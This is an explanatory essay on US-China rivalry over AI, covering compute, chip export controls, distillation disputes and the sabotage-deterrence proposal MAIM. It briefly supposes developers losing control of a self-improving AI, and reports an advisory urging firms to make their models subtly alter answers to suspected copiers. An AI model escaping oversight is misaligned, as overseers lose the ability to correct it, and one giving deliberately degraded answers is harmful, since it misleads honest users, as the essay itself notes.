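# AI and advantage between rival states, and the case for agreements and dispute resolution between their leaders

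## Why states treat AI as a matter of rivalry

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks which otherwise take human judgment, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, writing a computer program or planning a supply route. Armed forces have bought it for decades, mostly for narrow tasks. Over the past ten years the larger powers have come to see it as a source of national strength that could decide who wins a war, which states can spy on or disable others, and whose terms prevail in a dispute. The United States and China are well ahead of other countries, and each watches the other's progress with suspicion.

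### Models, weights and compute

The competition centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One such model can hold a conversation, write software, work on mathematics and draw up plans, whereas older military AI did one job, such as picking out trucks in drone footage. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the US developer OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) think general models may eventually change relations between states more than specialised ones.

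A developer trains such a model by having computers work through enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's output improves. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without having paid for the training, which is why intelligence services want to steal weights. Some developers give them away. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and adapt it. A developer cannot recall such a model, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace. Open-weight models also shorten any lead, because they catch up with closed ones in a few months, according to Centre for Future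 Generations' *Beyond the binary*.

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the largest current models took more than ten billion times as much compute to train as the largest models of 2010. Compute also matters after training, because a country with more chips can run more copies of a model and let each copy work longer on a problem. Since late 2024, developers have got better answers by giving models more time before they reply.

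This need for chips and money largely explains why a handful of firms lead. Companies, not universities, produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, according to United Nations University. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 50 notable models from the United States that year, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The index's web page, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China, which is a similar ratio. Quartz, reporting on the same index, puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The second figure understates Chinese investment, because government funds there have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000. The United States also holds 74% of the world's compute, according to a White House estimate that Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, takes from the magazine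 Fortune.

China has done better than those numbers suggest. Its laboratories have learned to get more out of fewer chips, and Kumari cites one firm's data in which Chinese models handled about three quarters of the engineering tasks it tracked at roughly a fifth of the cost of American models. Experts interviewed in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) put the American lead at a few months.

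### Five routes from AI to state power

Pruet and colleagues point out that general inventions have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, a clock for working out longitude on trading voyages, also brought distant coasts within reach of European navies. AI may shift the balance of power indirectly in this way, as well as directly.

AI most directly gives a state an advantage over its rivals by speeding up intelligence and targeting. Software can sift satellite images, video and intercepted signals and propose targets sooner than a staff of officers could. Soldiers in the US Army's 2025 Scarlet Dragon exercise approved AI-assisted strikes in under 30 seconds, according to Freethink's *Cheap AI is causing a power shift in the world's militaries*. That figure measures approval speed in an exercise, so it is little evidence of whether the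 targets were right.

Autonomous weapons go a step further, because software takes over some of the fighting. Some Ukrainian attack drones are partly autonomous. When Russian jamming cuts the pilot's radio link, onboard software keeps the drone locked on the target the pilot chose and flies the last stretch. How far to go beyond that is a question of human control, the rule that a person, not an AI system, makes a given military decision. US policy still keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write in their foreword to Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues' *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), but AI is spreading through the warning and decision-support systems around those decisions.

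In cyber operations, AI can find and exploit flaws in an adversary's software. In 2026 the American company Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Chinese officials first saw the model as American hype or a pretext for shutting China out. Later, she writes, they began to worry that US firms would build such tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics networks exposed.

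Weapons research is a slower route to advantage, but its effects may be larger. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research into undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. Those submarines carry nuclear missiles and deter attack because nobody can find them. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, and even research ten times faster might find that submarines remain hard to detect.

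The last route is economic growth, since a richer state can afford more of everything else. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) contains the most explicit version of the argument. Economies have lately doubled about every 30 years, and when two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. If AI could do both mental and physical work, output could buy more labour, which would make more output, and a larger economy would then grow at a faster rate than a smaller one. The simplest curve with that property is Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. If two economies follow this curve and one starts at twice the size of the other, the larger will be eleven times the size of the smaller by the time it has grown tenfold.

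The curve leaves out trade and copying between countries. Because of trade, the unit that matters is the trading bloc, and a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Laggards can also copy what leaders invent, and Forethought finds this objection the hardest to answer. Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

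None of these routes works without institutions that can use the technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the services absorb it.

### Ordinary and decisive advantage

These routes mostly offer ordinary advantages. Quicker targeting or better hacking tools help in a war and make it more damaging for the other side, but the other side can still fight, retaliate and eventually copy them. A decisive advantage is one so large that rivals can no longer resist or retaliate effectively. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known version of the idea, defining a "decisive strategic advantage" as one that would let its holder "achieve complete world domination". Bostrom's definition is stricter than the one used here, because a state could put itself beyond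 effective retaliation without being able, or wanting, to rule the world.

The argument over AI depends largely on this distinction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes as making the clearest case for racing, expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to bring a military edge comparable perhaps only to nuclear weapons. If he is right, a rival's success is intolerable and almost any haste is justified. But *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that AI short of superintelligence might spread gradually through economies, as the machines of the Industrial Revolution did, in which case the leading state might not gain a decisive edge.

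Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle to a decisive advantage. Nuclear powers try to keep a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even very advanced military AI would not shield a country from an adversary's warheads as long as they are easier to hide than to find. That condition would no longer hold in the submarine scenario.

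Time is the other obstacle to turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives several reasons why this may never happen. AI may improve in many small steps, none of them enough on its own. New weapons still have to be built in factories, and robotics has advanced slowly by comparison. The leading laboratories will probably not be secure enough any time soon to keep out the best state hackers. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, and Tal Feldman argue that the value of a lead depends on how AI develops. If progress continues to superintelligence, even a narrow lead could prove decisive, but if AI stays uneven and hits limits, a government does better to spread its use than to concentrate all its resources on the most advanced systems. The value of a lead depends just as much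 on how easily others can catch up.

Nobody yet knows whether AI will give one state a decisive advantage, so governments act on what they expect. Shanahan and Reiner argue that what decision-makers believe AI can do matters as much as what it can do. A leader who thinks a rival is months from a decisive advantage has a reason to act now, even if that belief is wrong.

### The security dilemma and the commitment problem

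Two ideas from the study of war explain why such fears are hard to talk away, even between governments that would prefer peace.

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates it with the British and German navies before the First World War. Britain needed a strong fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built up its own navy, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, saw a mortal threat, because a Germany that commanded the sea could land its army in Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain closer to Berlin. Grey was right about the German fleet but did not see how threatening Britain's fleet looked to Germany.

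Jervis thinks the dilemma is most severe when a state could not survive being cheated, and less severe when it has some time and room for error. American officials disagreed on this point when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country could stay safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, while supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. The quarrel over AI often takes the same form. A 2025 paper from the National Defense University, which trains American officers, describes China's AI investment as an attempt to erode American deterrence, and the Chinese worry over Mythos is nearly the same, with the sides reversed.

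A commitment problem arises when a state cannot make a promise that others can trust it to keep once it is stronger. This can happen even when each side understands the other's motives perfectly. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the example of Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The islands were hardly worth a war, but the Finns believed that Stalin would use the stronger position to press for more, and no promise to the contrary could bind him. They refused, and a costly war followed that both sides had wished to avoid.

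Fearon applies the same reasoning to states in relative decline. Such a state may fight early even if it never expects its rival to attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once the rival had grown stronger. German leaders saw Russia's military growth in roughly this way in 1914, and Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes. Powell (2006) later argued that Fearon's several kinds of commitment problem share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power that no bargain made today can offset. If optimists about AI's military value are right, an AI breakthrough could cause such a shift.

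### The rivalry since 2017

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a national plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. That September Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. American officials and commentators have repeated the remark ever since, though Russia has not become a leader. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Washington has since loosened some of these controls and approved sales of one strong Nvidia chip, the H200, but DigiChina's contributors report that by May 2026 Beijing was holding up the purchases, partly from fear of depending on American technology. Despite the looser controls, rhetoric in Washington has not softened. Senator Jim Banks said in March 2026 that if China won the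 AI race it would "dominate us" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks on AI*, 2026). On 13 September, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in AI capability, President Donald Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). In the same conversation Trump said that relations with China's president, Xi Jinping, were excellent and that the two countries would get along.

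### Four answers, and what divides them

Trump thinks the United States should stay ahead of China and that winning will itself help to manage AI's dangers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Advocates of sabotage deterrence want states to deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable its AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang named this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in 2025. Others want governments to limit frontier AI by agreement, so that neither side has to run risks merely because the other might. Under the most modest proposal, governments would not limit the pace of AI but would agree on an incident channel, through which they warn or question each other about AI incidents that could look like attacks, and a dispute body, a standing commission that hears complaints about compliance.

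Some people combine these views. Amodei wants pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. He also wants tighter chip controls on China and, according to Kumari, accepts that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. Some people in government are uneasy about the race too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, and a majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would personally accept.

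Much of the disagreement is about facts. Keeping the lead is a sound policy if a lead of some months can last and give a state an advantage its rival cannot undo, which depends on how fast AI improves and what it has changed in war. Sabotage works as a deterrent only if each side can see and reach the other's projects, and if the threat calms a rival instead of provoking one. An agreement to limit AI needs verification, a way for each party to check that the other is complying. Without it, Amodei would keep any deal narrow enough that cheating could not bring an overwhelming military advantage. Procedures require less trust, but they have to work in a crisis, and the record of Cold War hotlines and commissions is the best evidence on whether they do. All four approaches also depend on whether rivalry itself makes a war or an AI accident more likely, and by how much.

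## The case for keeping the lead

The Trump administration wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has given the bluntest reason. If China won, there would be "no day after tomorrow", Bessent said in Washington on 8 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*, and even the large American defence budget would not protect the country. Set out in steps, the argument is short:

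1. AI will decide which countries are strongest, in war and in the economy.
2. A rival that pulled ahead would use its lead to coerce others.
3. No government can rely on a rival's promise to slow down.
4. A government should therefore stay ahead, and should not slow down alone.

The claim that leading in AI brings power is mostly asserted. Trump, for example, has said that whoever wins AI wins, a line he also used at the UN General Assembly in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). This is true if AI brings a decisive advantage, but if it brings only ordinary ones, the defence budget would still matter a good deal.

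James Mulvenon, an expert on China's military, said in 2025 that decisions on chip sales would determine "which political system, which values" control the technology (Singh, *Tech curbs?*, 2025). China has shown that it will use its control of a critical supply to put pressure on other countries. In October 2025 it imposed sweeping export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. But Washington had extended its own export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies a month earlier, and both governments shelved their measures under a truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The episode is good evidence that Beijing will use leverage when pressed, but much weaker evidence that it would do so unprovoked.

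Bessent predicts that "China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). House Speaker Mike Johnson similarly told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Bessent's prediction is plausible if only America pauses, but a pause that each side could check would be different because it would not rest on trust.

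### A lead to win with, or a lead to spend

People who want to stay ahead disagree about what the lead is for. Some want to win for its own sake. The commentator Elliot Leavy thinks winning means either reaching superintelligence first or owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. Leavy argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) that a slowdown would endanger both, and China already leads in open-weight models, with three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months. But the two aims conflict, because an American company that released the weights of its best model would give away the lead in capability.

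Others value the lead because it gives whoever holds it time to be careful. Amodei defends chip controls on this ground. Bessent made a diplomatic version of the argument during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he said the Chinese were willing to hold useful talks on AI "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, *US can hold AI talks with China*, 2026).

Both camps support much the same chip controls today, but once the lead looked comfortable, Amodei would slow down and Leavy would keep going. Trump has mostly sounded like Leavy. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, though in November he announced that he and Xi would work on joint guardrails.

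### How the instruments are meant to work

The United States tries to keep its lead mainly through export controls on chips. A country short of the best chips has to train smaller models, or train them later. The 2022 controls also cover the machines that make chips, because a ban on chips alone would leave China free to make its own. In December 2024 the Commerce Department tightened these controls and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need permission to receive American goods. The aim, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), was to impair China's ability to produce the most advanced chips.

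This left a gap, because a Chinese developer could rent time on thousands of Nvidia processors in, say, Malaysia without importing one. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close it. Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of a chip's power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

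The rule blocks the obvious ways around its limit. The nationality of the ultimate parent company counts, so a Beijing firm cannot avoid the limit by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. Linked data centres count as one, so it cannot split a large training run among small sites. Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning. The rule also covers chips that are already installed, and some operators who already serve Chinese customers above the limit need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Because the department thinks chips are more likely to leak to China from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, shipments to those countries now need licences as well, with an exception for American companies.

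The rule may be open to challenge in court. The Commerce Department used to advise that its export rules didn't cover renting out computing power, since the customer receives no goods, and it had asked Congress for a law that would extend the rules to cover it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets the new rule as the department claiming that authority without such a law.

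There are early signs that US chip curbs hurt Chinese AI companies. Moonshot, a Beijing developer that rents much of its compute abroad, expects to go a year or more between major models, up from six months, if it loses that access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its next flagship might slip to the middle of 2027. These forecasts come from unnamed insiders a week after the rule took effect, and the actual delay may be shorter. Chinese firms also adapt. Z.AI, whose flagship is late, released a smaller model in November and says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size.

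Another cause of Z.AI's delay is distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The method is legal and common. But in a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese developers of doing it covertly on a vast scale, through resellers that hide who is asking, and called it the core of their strategy. Some of the detail looks doubtful, because the agencies date DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025 but list GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models it copied. Moonshot says its gains came from changes to its model's architecture. Chinese officials told American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique and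 that they were open to acting against outright theft, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

The agencies advise American companies to look for accounts that behave like data collectors, to share what they find, and to alter their answers subtly when they suspect copying, so that the copied model learns less. Altering answers also harms honest customers who are wrongly suspected. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects blocks on distillation to have an effect sooner than limits on compute. Copied answers help mainly with post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model for particular tasks, while compute limits affect the long pretraining runs behind each new flagship, he told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

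None of this helps if a rival steals the weights. President Biden's government had put an export control on the weights of the strongest closed models, but the November rule removed it, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The control had never been enforced, so little changes in practice, and protection still depends mostly on the companies' own security. Companies can also limit who uses a model, which prevents outsiders from querying it to distil it. Anthropic offers Mythos only to members of its Project Glasswing programme and sells the public Fable, which has some of the same abilities, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 on answers from Fable.

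### The quarrel over chip sales

The US government restricts chip sales to China but has also approved a great many. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Over the next six months the Commerce Department approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips that companies had asked for, according to House committee figures in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Tencent, which the Pentagon had already listed as linked to the Chinese military, was approved for all 150,000 it requested. Few chips arrived at first. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Nvidia then took $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October and has since stopped shipping them.

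Supporters of selling American chips to China argue that depending on them would make China easier to influence and lead it to invest less in its own. Nvidia and its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, made that case for years, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured sales. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* counters that Chinese companies already want the chips enough to smuggle them, and that China is still spending heavily on its own industry. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* describes a compromise proposed in 2025 by John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House panel on China. He would let American companies sell chips slightly better than the best China can mass-produce, and raise the limit as China improves. Under that plan, Nvidia could take business from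 Huawei without adding much to what China could do alone.

The plan's weakness is that it limits how good each chip is but sets few limits on how many China may buy. One estimate put 2025 production of Huawei's main AI chip at only 200,000. The Commerce Department approved more than four times that many chips in six months.

The quarrel became public in November 2026 over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips. American investigators suspect it of passing some of them to China, but Megaspeed says there is no evidence for this. Bessent said the Treasury and the State and Defense departments had wanted the company on the Entity List for months, but that Commerce "has the pen", according to Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Huang had resigned the day before over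 an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence suspects of spying for China, which Beijing denies.

Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row* reports that Trump, asked about the rift between Bessent and Lutnick, said one wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blow-up". Bessent prevailed in the next dispute. When the Commerce Department announced the rule on data centres abroad, it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Even so, Bessent expects the H200 to stay on sale, and Trump has suggested selling Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones exist.

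### The same argument in Beijing

Chinese commentators make much the same argument. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, said at a conference in Malaysia that China seeks leadership in AI because it "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He also said that China's control of rare earths would stop the United States from achieving its aim. Gao does not speak for the government, but its officials use similar language. When the United States blacklisted dozens of organisations in 2025, China's foreign ministry condemned "hegemonism" and the use of trade and technology as weapons, according to TRT Global's *US targets China's AI and tech firms in latest trade restrictions*.

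A Chinese planner has good reason to worry. American officials have shown since 2022 that they will cut off chips, and in 2026 they also tightened access to rented computers. A country that ran its hospitals, factories and army on a rival's AI would be exposed to similar cutoffs on a larger scale. Beijing's answer is self-reliance, and delaying the H200 purchases served that goal.

The programme has gone further in some parts of the industry than in others. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to take nearly 80% of the country's market for AI servers in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34% to 21%, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). American and Chinese restrictions both keep foreign chips out, so these market shares are weak evidence of how good Chinese chips are. Paul Triolo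 of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that the industry still struggles to supply enough compute for training. He thinks it will be clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

Chinese officials also say they do not want superintelligence and prefer specialised AI spread through industry. If that is true, an American lead in frontier models threatens China less than Gao suggests, and an American win would also matter less.

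### How far ahead is far enough?

If a lead is meant to provide breathing room, someone has to be able to say how large a lead is enough. People in Washington told Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI, that stricter controls would make the United States comfortable with slowing down later. Qian asked them "How far ahead is far ahead?" and reported in the newsletter ChinaTalk in December 2026 that nobody had a clear answer. Judging by the policies, a larger lead is always better, and on that view the country would never reach the point of slowing down.

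Qian argues that the fear does not depend on the measured gap. Evaluations have put Chinese models months behind for the past year, yet people in Washington keep finding other reasons to think China is about to win. Some point to Chinese talent, but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much. Others point to electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but it lacks the chips to use that power for AI. As for data, Chinese-language text makes up about 1.1% of web content, so laboratories in both countries pretrain largely on the same Western internet. Qian concludes that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against any limit on the speed of AI.

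This is a serious problem for Amodei's position but hardly one for Leavy's, since someone who wants to win needs no stopping point. Amodei's side could answer by calculating how long the lead has to be, which is the length of the planned slowdown plus a margin for measurement error and theft. If safety work needed three months and the estimate of the gap could be off by two, a five-month lead would be enough, before any allowance for theft. None of the people Qian spoke to offered such a calculation.

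But by Qian's own figures, post-training may take up 55% of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. Distillation helps most at that stage, so a lead that rests on post-training may be easier to copy than the chip shortage suggests.

If the policy works and the gap widens, Beijing will also have more reason to act before the gap becomes permanent, which is Fearon's point about declining states. China's commerce ministry has already threatened countermeasures against the November rule. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". An analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that a bill in Congress to further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment would probably cross a Chinese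 red line.

Supporters of keeping the lead can reply that China would seek independence whatever Washington did, since its national AI plan came five years before the 2022 controls. The controls may still have sped up that effort. Chan says they may have surprised Beijing, and that China has since made real progress in supplying its own chips.

A better reply is that Beijing has taken the controls calmly, though this is weak evidence of how China would react if it expected never to catch up. The controls hardly came up at the September summit in Washington, and two days after the Commerce Department announced the November rule, Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for another leader. China reacted this way while it was a few months behind and expected to catch up.

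Moolenaar's sliding limit might avoid frightening Beijing that much, because it would hold the gap in chips roughly steady. But if AI begins to speed up AI research, the leader in capability could increase its lead even while the gap in chips stayed the same, giving China more to fear without any change in American policy.

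## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage

A country that expects never to catch up with a rival in AI has a reason to act early. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a policy on that incentive in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect a great power to disable a rival's AI project before the rival reaches dominance, and they think that if every government expects this, none will try to become dominant. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was head of the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

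Readers were unsure whether Hendrycks and colleagues were predicting sabotage or recommending it. Wildeford and Delaney make this complaint early in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. A defender of MAIM replied under their article that it was a bit of both, since states can already cripple a threatening project and have reason to, and they should keep projects vulnerable to sabotage as the technology changes. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks.

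### Why a rival would not sit still

The argument starts from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the first state to achieve this could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. It could then develop weapons faster than others could counter them, perhaps including weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence. The commitment problem is extreme in this case. Hendrycks and Khoja write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends would not reassure Russia.

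A second danger is that the developer might lose control of the result of a recursion, because people would supervise very little of the process. This could happen whatever the leader's intentions, so even its allies would have reason to object. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* applies the argument to particular leaders, claiming that Xi would not "stand idly by" while the United States approached a monopoly, and neither would Putin, who has little chance of getting there first.

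All this assumes that a large gap opens between rivals. Wildeford and Delaney doubt it, because in 2025 China was only about six months behind and could very likely have stolen an American model if it wanted one. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also finds no threshold at which arriving a week early makes a country supreme. The advantage depends on how much more that country's AI can do. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI speeds up its own development, could let one country leap ahead, so today's gap in months is a poor guide. The defender under Wildeford and Delaney's article counts theft as a kind of sabotage, since a stolen copy narrows the gap that made the project threatening.

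Governments do not yet behave as the theory predicts. In a RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr writes that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat. Wildeford and Delaney add that most people see training a model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change, and say that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but that makes MAIM a forecast of how governments will come to think.

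### The ladder, and two companion policies

The proposal sets out a ladder of increasingly hostile measures. It starts with spying to find out what the rival is building, then moves to covert sabotage that spoils training runs, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities that threaten things other than AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, explains that the ladder gives the target a chance to back down at each step and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough.

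Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily bury them. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. To keep the threat from turning into a war, they want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke them, let each other verify what their data centres are doing, and avoid fortifying AI projects in ways a rival would see as an escalation.

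Deterrence is one of the strategy's three parts. The second is nonproliferation, which means keeping chips, model weights and dangerous abilities away from terrorists, since widely available AI with the skills of a hacker or virologist would make catastrophic attacks easier. The third is competitiveness, in which states keep using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces.

Both companion policies conflict with deterrence. Better security keeps terrorists away from model weights, but it also makes a project harder for a rival state to sabotage, so a laboratory would have to be secure enough to stop criminals but not the best government hackers. Competition is a problem because frontier models improve at many things at once. As MIRI points out, a model built to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research, which MAIM is supposed to discourage.

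### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and Khoja say the comparison with MAD is meant to help explain MAIM, and they object when critics judge MAIM by it. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM stops a project before it is finished. They liken this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But the comparison is still useful, because it shows how much of what supports nuclear deterrence a threat of sabotage would lack.

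A government can detect incoming missiles and large data centres, but it can't easily tell what the machines inside a data centre are doing, and Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to get better at spreading or hiding the work. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. Analysts also can't count AI as they count planes, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but blame the race itself, which would exist without Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). That is a fair point, but a policy of striking on suspicion depends on good information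 more than most policies do.

A nuclear launch is also an unmistakable red line. MAIM's best example of a red line for AI is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. MIRI objects that this is the latest point at which anyone could react, and that a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, so some of these steps have arguably been taken. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without defining one, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But a national blackout would be obvious, and there may be no equally clear moment when AI-assisted research becomes automated research.

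Sabotage is also far less certain to work than nuclear retaliation. Nuclear missiles that survive a first strike will almost certainly get through, but developers can restart a sabotaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other, which slowed AI development on both sides but never stopped it. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

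The attacker might also back down for fear of nuclear retaliation. Under the 2018 US nuclear posture review, a damaging enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and Wildeford and Delaney suspect that Chinese leaders would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares the AI race to Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The comparison also suits MAIM, since a small act of sabotage can frighten a rival by raising the chance of a war that neither side wants.

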